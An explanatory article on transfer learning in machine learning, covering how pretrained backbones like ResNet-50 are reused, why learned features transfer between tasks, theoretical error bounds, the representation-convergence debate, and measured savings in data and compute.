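# Cumulative progress in machine learning: how reusing trained models and earlier algorithms speeds new applications

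## What is reused when a new machine-learning system is built?

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People building a new machine-learning system usually start with a network that someone else has trained, a published method or existing data, and add a comparatively small part of their own. Progress in the field is cumulative to the extent that later projects reuse earlier work instead of repeating it.

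### Networks, weights and features

Most current systems are neural networks, which are long calculations built from simple units. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe each unit as multiplying its inputs by weights, adding the products and passing the total through a fixed function. The units form layers. The first layer takes in the raw input (for a photograph, the colour values of its pixels), later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones, and the last gives the answer, for instance a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object. The network's design fixes how many layers there are and how they connect, and within that design the weights determine what the network outputs for a given picture.

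Weights normally start as random numbers, so an untrained network's answers are useless. During training, a program gives the network an example with a recorded correct answer, measures the error in the network's answer, works out whether raising each weight a little would increase or decrease that error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The program repeats this with more examples, often for hundreds of thousands of rounds. The result is a file of numbers, the trained weights. Anyone who has that file and the network's design can run the network or train it further for another purpose.

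The network computes many intermediate numbers between the pixels and the answer, and some of these track recognisable properties of the picture, such as a texture or an edge at a certain angle. These properties are called features, and the part of a trained network that responds to a feature is called a feature detector.

Until about 2012, people mostly designed the features for image recognition by hand. The best-known example is the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), which Lowe (2004) described in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*. SIFT locates spots in an image that a program can find again after the image is enlarged, shrunk or rotated. An image of 500 by 500 pixels yields about 2,000 of them. SIFT divides the area around each spot into a grid of 4 by 4 cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in each cell, which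 gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers per spot. Lowe chose these sizes by trying alternatives and counting correct matches. The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), designed in 2005 for finding pedestrians, collects similar counts of edge directions over a dense grid. With both methods, engineers used machine learning only after the features were designed, to train a classifier on them.

SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing image features, was already reusable, since the same code ran on faces, aerial photographs and factory scenes. But improving it required someone to think of a better design. Learned features come from training, so more data and computing power can also improve them.

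The data came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers introduced in 2009. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that by August 2014 it held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. An annual contest, which began in 2010, used only 1,000 of these categories. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that "trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on the 2012 version of this smaller set. The smaller set is a lopsided sample of the world, since 118 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds and only three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver).

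On the test images from the 2010 ImageNet contest, a method built on SIFT ranked a wrong label first 45.7% of the time. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reported a rate of 37.5% with a learned network. In 2013 and 2014, several groups found that features learned on ImageNet also worked well for quite different image tasks.

### A classifier for ten birds

Suppose the staff of a nature reserve want a program that tells ten bird species apart (the target task), and they have about 100 labelled photographs of each species. They could train a large network from random weights, which is called training from scratch. But the network would have millions of weights and only about 1,000 photographs to learn from, so it would probably memorise those photographs and do badly on new ones.

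Developers can download ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from Microsoft Research. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the network. Its source task, the task it was first trained on, was to sort photographs into the ImageNet contest's 1,000 categories. He and colleagues trained it from scratch on 1.28 million pictures for up to 600,000 steps of 256 pictures each, or about 120 passes through the whole collection. A large first training run like this is called pretraining.

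ResNet-50 converts a 224-by-224-pixel image, layer by layer, into a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. It then averages over the 49 positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole image. The last layer converts these into scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

The reserve has no use for those categories, so its staff remove the last layer. They keep the rest, called the backbone, which turns a photograph into 2,048 features, and add a new last layer, called the head. For each of the ten species, the head multiplies every feature by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. A standard formula then turns the ten sums into probabilities. The head therefore has 2,048 × 10 + 10 = 20,490 weights to learn. The original network has 25,557,032, according to *resnet50*, a documentation page for the widely used software library PyTorch. About two million of those were in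 the discarded layer. The staff reuse the other 23.5 million or so and train fewer than one in a thousand of the weights in their finished system.

If the staff leave the backbone's weights unchanged, they are using frozen features. The program can then run each photograph through the backbone once and store the result, so the remaining training uses only a table of 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns, which an ordinary laptop can handle. The staff can also fine-tune the backbone by continuing to train it in small steps, so that its features adapt to plumage and beaks. Both methods are forms of transfer learning, which uses what a network learned on a source task to do better, or learn faster, on a target task.

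*Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017) compares the two procedures on a still smaller problem, telling ants from bees with about 120 training pictures of each. The backbone is ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. Fine-tuning took 37 seconds on a graphics processor and reached 92.8% accuracy at best; training with frozen features took 28 seconds and reached 94.8%. The difference is three pictures out of about 150, which is weak evidence that either procedure is better. Both results also make transfer learning look more effective than it generally is, because the ant and bee pictures are a small subset of ImageNet and the backbone may have trained on some of them. The bird example has a milder form of the same advantage, since ImageNet's 1,000 categories include dozens of kinds of birds.

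ResNet-50 is still in everyday use, although it is old by the field's standards and larger backbones outperform it. *Pothole Detection and Recognition based on Transfer Learning* (2025) applies it to road damage, and *Healthy Harvests* (2026) compares it with other classifiers for diseased guavas.

### Transfer learning before 2012

Researchers copied weights into new tasks long before the networks that made this routine existed. *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976* (Bozinovski, 2020) reviews experiments from the 1970s and early 1980s with letters drawn on a grid of 7 by 5 dots. An untrained network needed 395 trials to learn the alphabet of one computer terminal. A network that had already learned another terminal's alphabet needed 178, but most of the letters were identical on the two machines, which makes the improvement less striking. Bozinovski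 also recorded a case where earlier training slowed learning. After learning E and F, a network took eight teaching trials to learn A and B, while an untrained one took two.

Pratt met the same difficulty in the early 1990s, in *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*. Networks that began with plain copies of a source network's weights ended up less accurate than networks that began with random ones, apparently because large copied weights were slow to change even where they were useless for the new task. Pratt therefore measured how much each copied unit helped to separate the new data and shrank the weights of the unhelpful ones. The networks then learned faster on six of seven tasks and equally fast on the seventh, and their final accuracy matched that of networks that began with random weights. Later in the decade Rich Caruana developed multitask learning, in which one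 network trains on several related tasks at once and shares its inner layers among them. By 2010 there was enough work for Sinno Pan and Qiang Yang to write a survey that became the standard reference and organised the field around what to transfer, how, and when.

### Weights, designs and data

Trained weights are one of several things that new projects reuse, and the most convenient, because they store the results of an expensive training run in a form that is nearly free to copy. ResNet-50's weights file, for example, is 97.8 megabytes, and a programmer can load it with one line of code. A model whose weights anyone may download and build on is called an open-weight model, though its licence may still restrict how people use it.

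Algorithms and designs can be reused without trained weights, because they are shared as publications and code. One example is the shortcut connection, which made ResNet-50 possible. Before 2015, adding layers to an image network had stopped helping beyond a certain depth. In tests by He and colleagues, a plain 34-layer network got 28.5% of ImageNet's validation pictures wrong, while an 18-layer one got 27.9% wrong. They then added shortcuts, each of which adds the input *x* of a small block of layers to the block's output. The layers now have to learn only a correction *F*(*x*), and the block computes *F*(*x*) + *x*. The 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, with no additional weights. Anyone can build shortcuts into a new network without copying weights from an old one, and the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models, also includes them. Reusing a complete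 design also leaves developers fewer decisions to make. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025) tried four published networks on pictures of a neighbouring galaxy and kept ResNet-50 because it did best overall.

People also reuse data. ImageNet cost millions of dollars in research funding, according to the *Fine-Tuning* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. Its builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning. The outputs of earlier models can also serve as data. The reserve's staff might have a large, expensive model label 100,000 unsorted bird photographs and then train a small, cheap one on those labels. This method, called distillation, doesn't require access to the large model's weights, so a company can keep its weights secret while everyone allowed to query its model reuses the outputs.

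In practice, these kinds of reuse mix. PyTorch offers two sets of weights for the same ResNet-50 architecture. The older set, from a simple training procedure, labels 76.1% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, and the newer set labels 80.9%. Better training methods produced the improvement, but most users get it as a new file of weights, without needing to know anything about the methods.

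### Four claims about reuse

People often conflate four claims about what this reuse achieves, but evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The most modest claim about reuse is that it reduces the data and computing needed to build a single application. In principle, this is easy to test by building a bird classifier with and without a pretrained backbone and comparing how many photographs and how much computing each version needs to reach the same accuracy.

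Evidence that gains build on one another, with one improvement becoming the starting point for the next, has to come from chains of work. For example, He and colleagues took their basic layout from VGG, an earlier family of image networks, and added shortcuts that later designers adopted. Cheap applications do not show that gains accumulate, since probably nobody will ever build on the reserve's classifier, however little it cost.

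It is hard to show that reuse makes AI capabilities as a whole advance faster. That would require a measure of overall progress and an estimate of how fast it would have gone with less reuse, which nobody can observe directly. Even a thousand new classifiers for birds, potholes and guavas may not extend what the best systems can do, because they apply an existing ability to new subjects. Reuse might even slow some kinds of progress if everyone improves the same few designs and neglects the alternatives.

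Finally, reuse might make progress harder to anticipate. Faster progress is not necessarily less predictable, since a forecaster can extend the trend if it is regular, and even slow progress can come in jumps. But once a suitable backbone exists, developing a new use for it may take only a few days and a few hundred examples, so outsiders get little warning. Pretraining the backbone is the slow and expensive part, though, and a forecaster who knows of that run has at least some notice that new uses may follow.

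## Why do features learned for one task work for another?

The nature reserve's bird classifier works only if the features that ResNet-50 learned for ImageNet's 1,000 categories also help tell ten local species apart. Pretraining adjusts the weights only to reduce errors on the source task, so the resulting features may not be useful for anything else.

Some learned features are clearly general. Image networks nearly always learn the same first-layer features, edges at various angles and blobs of colour, whatever pictures they train on. The last layer is specific to the source task, because each of its units stands for one of that task's categories. The features therefore change from general to specific somewhere in between. By 2014 several groups, including Zeiler and Fergus, had successfully reused the upper layers of ImageNet networks, but nobody had measured where that change happens.

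### Copying layers from one half of ImageNet to the other

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how well features transfer between tasks in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two groups of 500, A and B, each with about 645,000 pictures, and trained an eight-layer network from scratch on each group. The baseline was the network trained on B, which labelled 62.5% of B's validation pictures correctly.

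For each *n* from 1 to 7, they then copied the first *n* layers of the A network into a new network, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained only those layers on B. If the new network matches the baseline, A's first *n* layers are as useful for B as layers trained on B itself.

A lower score is harder to interpret. The copied features may be too specific to A, but cutting a network in two and retraining the upper part might also lower the score. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied the first *n* layers of the B network, froze them, and retrained the rest on B. Those features already suit the task, so any drop in score must come from splitting and retraining the network. The paper describes the results at each depth as follows.

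| Layers copied and frozen | Copied from B (control) | Copied from A | Main cause of the loss from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | No loss | Almost no loss | – |
| 3 | Some loss | Slight loss | Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other |
| 4–5 | Largest loss | Clear loss | Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other |
| 6–7 | Close to the baseline | Clear loss, reaching 8 percentage points at layer 7 | Features too specific to A |

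The losses in the control were unexpected, because the original B network had a good set of upper layers, yet training from random weights did not find it again. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to neighbouring layers in the middle of the network adapting to each other as they train together, so that each depends on the exact behaviour of the other. Once the lower layer is frozen, only the new upper layer can adapt. The problem mostly disappears near the top of the network, where there is less to relearn.

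Fine-tuning removed both kinds of loss. When the copied layers could also keep training, the control networks returned to the baseline. The networks that started from A's layers beat it by 1.6 percentage points on average, and by 2.1 points when they started with at least five of those layers. Longer training does not explain the gain, because the fine-tuned controls trained for just as long and still finished 1.4 points behind the transferred networks on average. A simple explanation is that the transferred networks had learned from twice as many different pictures. B's 645,000 pictures are a large training set, so pretraining can help even projects that have plenty of data.

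The experiment used one network design and one source of photographs. Its two tasks were also unusually similar because it split the categories at random. ImageNet has 13 categories of cat, from tabbies to snow leopards, and about half of them fall in each group.

### Distance between tasks

Yosinski and colleagues repeated the experiment with less similar tasks, putting 551 categories of man-made things in one group and 449 categories of natural things in the other. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the more similar tasks. Features from the distant task were still better than random ones. Networks whose first three layers had random frozen weights did little better than guessing, although different training settings might have helped them.

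The reserve's simplest plan, which freezes everything except the last layer, corresponds to the seven-layer case, where features are most specific to the source task. It can still be the best plan when photographs are scarce. In a supplementary test, Yosinski and colleagues trained the same eight-layer design from scratch on all 1,000 categories. It reached 55.2% accuracy with up to 1,300 pictures per category and 38.4% with 250. With 100 per category, as many as the reserve has, it stayed at chance. In that last case the network never began to learn, so the result probably overstates how hard the task is.

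Azizpour, Razavian and colleagues (2014), in *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation*, tested a much wider range of tasks. They ranked the tasks by how far they judged each to be from ImageNet, from sorting everyday objects to finding other photographs of the same building or sculpture. For each task they took features from different layers of an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet. The last layer worked best for everyday objects, many of which are ImageNet categories. Layer 7 was best for indoor scenes, and layer 6 for most of the rest, including all the search tasks. Developers whose target task is far from ImageNet may therefore do better to discard more than the last layer.

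Azizpour and colleagues also compared ImageNet with Places, a larger collection of photographs labelled by type of scene, using the same layer throughout. The scores below are all percentages, but the measure differs between tasks, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Target task | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on Places |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 64.9 | 69.3 |
| Bird species | 62.7 | 42.2 |
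| Cat and dog breeds | 78.4 | 49.9 |
| Flower species | 90.5 | 82.4 |
| Finding the same sculpture | 52.0 | 44.2 |

Places was better for scenes but, despite its size, worse for everything else here. This is unsurprising for birds and pets, since ImageNet has many categories of both. That overlap doesn't explain the sculptures as well, and Azizpour and colleagues suggest the reason is that ImageNet's labels are more varied. They tested this by shrinking ImageNet to 50%, 20% and 10% of its pictures. Removing whole categories hurt performance on the target tasks more than removing the same number of pictures evenly from all categories. Other researchers have found that the number of pictures per category matters more than the number of categories, so it is unsettled which matters more.

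### An error bound for shared features

Statistical learning theory offers a reason why variety in the source data should matter. Suppose that the right answer in every task depends on the same set of features, and that tasks differ only in how a head combines them. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) gives conditions under which learning such tasks together beats learning them separately. Leaving aside factors for the complexity of the models, its bound on the error in a new task has the form 1/√*t* + 1/√*m*, where *t* is the number of source tasks and *m* the number of examples of the new task. More examples per source task do not reduce the first term. The bound therefore fits practice poorly, because developers usually pretrain on few tasks with a lot of data for each.

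Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, obtained a bound that falls with all the source data. They did so by assuming that the source tasks are diverse and that inputs follow the same distribution in every task. Without constants and logarithms, it is:

error on the new task ≲ (1/ν) × √[(*C*(H) + *t* × *C*(F)) / (*n* × *t*)] + √[*C*(F) / *m*]

The error here is the excess over the best possible predictor, the one with the true features and the true head. The symbols are:

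- *C*(H), the complexity of the shared part (the backbone), which for simple models is roughly the number of adjustable weights
- *C*(F), the complexity of one head, measured in the same way
- *t*, the number of source tasks, and *n*, the number of examples of each
- *m*, the number of examples of the new task
- ν (the Greek letter nu), the diversity of the source tasks, where a higher value means more diverse

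The first term is the error from learning the backbone, which all *n* × *t* source examples help to reduce. The second is the error from learning the new head, which depends only on the target data. A developer who ignores the source tasks has to learn both parts from the *m* target examples, and the corresponding bound is √[(*C*(H) + *C*(F)) / *m*].

For example, suppose the backbone has complexity 100,000, each head has complexity 100, ν is 0.5, and there are 100 source tasks with 100,000 examples each, or 10 million in all. The first term is then √(110,000 / 10,000,000) / 0.5, or about 0.21. With 10,000 examples of the new task, the second term is √(100 / 10,000) = 0.1, so the total is 0.31. Training from scratch on the same 10,000 examples gives √(100,100 / 10,000), or about 3.2, which is ten times as much. Reaching 0.31 from scratch would take about a million examples. Because the formula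 leaves out constants, the ratios are more meaningful than the values.

More target data cannot push the total below 0.21, because it does not correct flaws in the backbone. Training from scratch has no such minimum, and in this example its bound is the lower of the two with more than about 2.1 million target examples.

Diversity matters because features are evaluated in training only through the answers that the heads produce from them. Suppose the true features are colour and shape, but every source task depends on colour alone. A backbone that computes shape badly will then have no extra error in pretraining, but it will fail on the first new task that needs shape. Tripuraneni and colleagues define ν so that if flawed features add some amount of error on average across the source tasks, they add at most that amount divided by ν to any new task, apart from a small remainder. In the numerical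 example above, lowering ν from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the total from 0.31 to 2.2, which removes most of the advantage over training from scratch.

When the heads are linear, ν reflects how strongly the source tasks use the feature, or combination of features, that they use least. Learning ten independent features therefore takes at least ten source tasks. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) extends the condition to models of systems that change over time and adds that nothing constrains the features where there are no training inputs. ImageNet is nominally a single task, but a network trained on it has separate last-layer weights for each category, so the task can be treated as a thousand small ones. On that reading, removing categories lowers ν while removing pictures lowers only *n*, which would explain what Azizpour and colleagues found.

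Later work has improved the rates for simpler models. For linear regression with *d* raw inputs and *r* shared features, the best known rate is *dr*²/(*nt*) + *r*/*m*, according to *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026). Because this rate has no square roots, doubling the data halves the error bound, whereas it cuts the bound in the general formula by only 29%.

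None of this predicts how well a particular classifier will do. The reserve's head has 20,490 weights and is trained on 1,000 photographs, so the second term alone is about 4.5, and some constants in the full theorem run into the thousands. Heads of this kind work anyway, and one reason may be that counting weights overstates complexity. Azizpour and colleagues found that about 500 combinations of their network's 4,096 features were enough for every task, and that 5 to 50 worked reasonably well for many. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible weights, which did not happen in Yosinski and colleagues' control networks. Finally, it assumes that the backbone stays frozen, and Tripuraneni and colleagues list fine-tuning as an open problem.

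### Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

The bound assumes that one set of features suits all the tasks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes, even one on pictures and another on text, are converging on the same representation, which reflects the statistical structure of the world. A representation here is the list of numbers that a network computes for each input. If the hypothesis is right, the choice of source task should matter less as networks improve, because all sufficiently capable networks would have similar features.

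To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues take each photograph and list the ten others whose numbers are closest to its own, making one list per network. They then count how many photographs appear in both lists. The score is the average fraction shared, from 0 to 1. To compare an image network with a language model, they give photographs to the first and the matching captions to the second.

Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks also had more similar features. Better language models also had features more similar to those of image networks, as measured on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The highest similarity scores between language and image models were only about 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01, so the similarity is real, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether it is strong.

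Huh and colleagues suggest that convergence happens because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, because larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and because training favours simple solutions. They also prove it for an idealised case in which every event has exactly one picture and one caption. When a network learns to recognise which observations tend to occur together, the similarity it assigns to two items at its best equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. In the idealised case, these frequencies are the same for pictures and captions, so the similarities are too. Real data don't meet this condition, and their own counterexample is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture conveys. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) puts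 most weight on the first of the three causes and argues that the diversity of tasks drives convergence, which is close to the role of ν in the error bound.

Much of the later criticism concerns measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations have nothing in common. Wider layers produce more accidental correlation, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. Gröger and colleagues estimated this accidental similarity by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation between language-model ability and one widely used measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation with nearest-neighbour overlap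 stayed near 0.85. They concluded that representations converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think this misidentifies what networks have in common. They linked all the items in each representation into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then compared which links appeared in both trees. These links span the whole collection, and agreement on them also rose with capability. Agreement was weaker when the links' lengths had to match too. Networks therefore seem to converge on which items are related, near and far, and much less on exact distances.

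Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report a more damaging result for the claim about pictures and text in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. Given millions, an image network may match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with others that name the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. But agreement between pictures and text held up when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, which suggests that the two kinds of network share broad categories and arrange the details differently.

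Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the trend of agreeing more with image networks as their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests rose. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general knowledge test and agreement with an image network was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with careful, detailed ones. The better captions also raised the overlap above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between networks of the same kind. However, Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so their result supports the trend only for broad categories. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, longer captions stopped helping at 100 to 250 words.

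Researchers also disagree about what convergence would mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that correlations cannot establish what a feature represents. For instance, if herons nearly always appear beside water, two networks could have perfectly correlated features that seem to represent herons but actually respond to the water.

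The well-supported part of the hypothesis covers most reuse, since a developer who wants to classify photographs normally starts from a network trained on photographs. But agreement between two such networks is weak evidence that either will suit a new task. They may agree because they were trained on similar pictures, in which case they will also lack the same features.

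## How much data, computing and time does a pretrained backbone save?

In 2013, soon after an ImageNet network first beat hand-designed features, researchers began publishing comparisons of image classifiers with and without a pretrained backbone. The differences were large enough to change how people built these classifiers.

### The first comparisons

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet, which took about 12 days on one graphics processor. They then froze the first seven layers and trained only a new last layer on Caltech-101, a collection of about 9,000 photographs in 101 categories. With 15 training photographs per category, this classifier reached 83.8% accuracy, while the same design trained from scratch on the same photographs reached 22.8%. With 30 per category, the figures were 86.5% and 46.5%.

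These gaps exaggerate what the backbone saved, because nobody with 1,500 pictures had to train such a large network from scratch. The realistic alternative was a classifier that used hand-designed features. Zeiler and Fergus list best results for earlier methods of 73.2% with 15 pictures per category and 84.3% with 30, so frozen ImageNet features did about as well with 15 pictures per category as those methods did with 30. On Caltech-256, a larger collection, the frozen features beat the best earlier method with six pictures per category instead of 60. Training the new last layer for Caltech-101 took 17 minutes.

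Zeiler and Fergus also removed 44 Caltech-101 pictures and 243 Caltech-256 pictures that they found in ImageNet, then repeated the pretraining so that the backbone had not trained on test pictures. Their method did less well on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs of whole scenes, where it averaged 79.0% against 82.2% for the best specialised system and beat that system in only 5 of 20 categories. One handicap was that the new last layer could predict only one object per picture, while PASCAL pictures can show several.

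In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) applied the same idea to more tasks, which they picked to be progressively less like ImageNet classification. They used OverFeat, a published ImageNet network, as the backbone and never changed its weights. For each picture, they took 4,096 numbers from one of the network's upper layers. To classify pictures, they trained a linear classifier on these numbers, similar to the reserve's head. To find other photographs of the same object, they trained no classifier and ranked pictures by how close their numbers were to the query picture's. A second version added standard techniques, such as using cropped and rotated copies of each training picture and, for buildings and sculptures, comparing smaller patches.

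The scores below are percentages, but the measure differs between tasks.

| Task | Best specialised system | OverFeat features, plain | OverFeat features with extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flower species | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| Attributes of people, such as hats or long hair | 69.9 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
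| Finding the same Paris building | 78.2 | 49.5 | 79.5 |
| Finding the same Oxford building | 81.7 | 32.2 | 68.0 |
| Finding the same sculpture | 45.4 | 24.1 | 42.3 |

The plain features beat the specialised systems on everyday objects and attributes of people, but they lost on scenes, birds and flowers until Razavian and colleagues added the extras. Even with the extras, they lost on Oxford's buildings, which look much alike, and on sculptures, which have little texture. The search results also look somewhat better than they should, because the comparison leaves out competing methods that check the geometry of a match or need a lot of memory.

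The backbone also saved labour. The best competing method for indoor scenes, for example, took weeks to select and train its detectors for parts of a scene. But neural-network methods tailored to the task scored higher than frozen features. A network that other researchers had designed for attributes of people scored 79.0. Another group located the parts of each bird and then computed network features for them, which raised the bird score to 65.0.

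### Training from scratch for longer

Neither of these studies tested how well a network trained from scratch could perform with plenty of data and time. By 2018 most researchers believed that training an object detector from scratch was difficult, and nearly all detectors started from ImageNet weights.

He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, tested this belief on object detection, which involves drawing a box around each object in a picture and naming it. They used COCO, which has about 118,000 training photographs, 80 categories and roughly seven labelled objects per picture. Their detector's ResNet-50 backbone started from either ImageNet weights or random ones. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises with correct names and well-placed boxes.

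After 180,000 training steps, a normal length for fine-tuning, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the pretrained detector scored 41.1 and the other 41.3. A much larger detector also scored about the same either way, with 50.3 after pretraining and 50.9 from scratch.

Earlier attempts had struggled partly because networks of this kind rescale their internal numbers using averages over the pictures in each training step, and those averages are unreliable when only two large pictures fit on each processor. A pretrained network can get around this by keeping the averages from its pretraining, which an untrained network doesn't have. He and colleagues used two newer methods of rescaling that avoid the problem. Otherwise they changed only the length of training and kept settings that earlier developers had chosen for fine-tuning.

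On COCO, the pretrained backbone mostly saved its users time, because they needed about a third as many training steps to reach nearly the same accuracy. That saving depends on somebody else having already done the pretraining. Including pretraining, the two routes take almost the same total amount of work. Pretraining followed by 180,000 steps of fine-tuning processes about 9.5 trillion pixels, and 540,000 steps from scratch process about 9.1 trillion. Pixels are a fairer unit than images for this comparison because ImageNet's images are much smaller than COCO's.

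Then He and colleagues repeated the comparison with fewer COCO images. For the smaller sets, they chose the training settings that worked best for the pretrained detector and used them for the other detector too.

| Training pictures | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

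With 10,000 pictures, the detector trained from scratch still caught up with the pretrained one, although it needed 220,000 steps instead of 60,000. With 3,500 or 1,000, it did not catch up however long it trained. With 1,000, it fitted the training pictures as closely as the pretrained detector but did much worse on new ones, and better settings raised its score only to 5.4.

The number of pictures is only a rough guide to where that range begins. PASCAL VOC has 15,000 training pictures, yet a detector trained on them from scratch scored only 77.6, against 82.7 with pretraining. This is, He and colleagues suspect, because VOC has fewer labelled objects and categories. At 2.3 objects per picture, it has about 35,000 labelled objects, which is between the roughly 25,000 in 3,500 COCO pictures and the 70,000 in 10,000. The reserve has 1,000 photographs, most of them presumably of a single bird,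 so a backbone should save it data as well as time.

How much pretraining helps also depends on the task. When He and colleagues counted only boxes that fitted an object closely, detectors trained from scratch beat the pretrained ones by about one point. ImageNet pretraining teaches a network to sort whole pictures into categories, which doesn't require finding exactly where an object is, so it gives little help with locating objects. This may be why pretraining didn't improve the final accuracy of detectors but did improve Yosinski and colleagues' classifiers, even with plenty of target data. Much larger source collections made only a small difference to detection. Other researchers had pretrained on 3,000 times as many pictures as ImageNet has, and their detectors improved by about 1.5 points.

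### A formula for the data saved

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) found a formula for how much data pretraining saves when data are scarce. They trained language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights, while others had first trained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text.

Suppose that a pretrained model reaches a certain error after fine-tuning on some amount of Python. A model of the same size that starts from scratch will need more Python to reach the same error. The additional amount is the effective data transferred, and Hernandez and colleagues found that it follows a simple rule:

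effective data transferred = *k* × *D*^α × *N*^β

- *D* is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters
- *N* is the number of weights in the model, without those that encode its vocabulary and the positions of words
- *k*, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments; for transfer from text to Python they are 19,000, 0.18 and 0.38

For example, if a developer has a model with 100 million weights and 1 million characters of Python, *D*^0.18 is about 12 and *N*^0.38 is about 1,100. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 19,000 gives about 250 million characters, so pretraining on ordinary text is worth 250 times as much Python as the developer has.

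Because both exponents are well below 1, the benefit grows slowly. With 10 million characters of Python instead of 1 million, the model gains the equivalent of about 380 million characters, which is only 38 times the real data. In the original example, a model with a tenth of the weights gains about 100 million characters. Making the model ten times larger adds about as much transferred data as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data. In the experiments, once data were the bottleneck, models trained from scratch stopped improving with size, while pretrained models of the same sizes kept improving.

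The constants also depend on the source data. Hernandez and colleagues pretrained a second set of models on half text and half code in languages other than Python. For these, *k* was 210,000, α was 0.096 and β was again 0.38, so the model in the example would gain about 870 million characters, 3.5 times as much as from text alone. This advantage shrinks as the amount of Python data grows.

Python in the ordinary text might have explained the transfer. Hernandez and colleagues checked by adding a known amount of Python, equal to 0.3% of the text. If hidden Python had been responsible for the transfer, this would have doubled the effective data. The effective data rose by a factor of 4.5, so most of the original transfer must have come from the text itself.

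The formula applies only when data are scarce. Hernandez and colleagues count data as scarce when there is no more than a tenth of the Python they estimate a model of that size needs to get within 1% of the performance it would reach with unlimited data. Within this range the formula fitted results for model sizes that varied by a factor of more than 10,000 and dataset sizes that varied by a factor of 1,000. It is still approximate. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, they give the transferred data as about 1,000 times the real data, but the formula gives 475 times.

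With plentiful data, pretraining could hurt performance. Models with about a million weights did better when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data they needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that pretraining leaves the weights in a state that suits the source data and later training does not fully undo it. The large copied weights in Pratt's networks were similarly slow to change. Hernandez and colleagues did not look for training settings that might fix the problem, and they note that large models may not have it.

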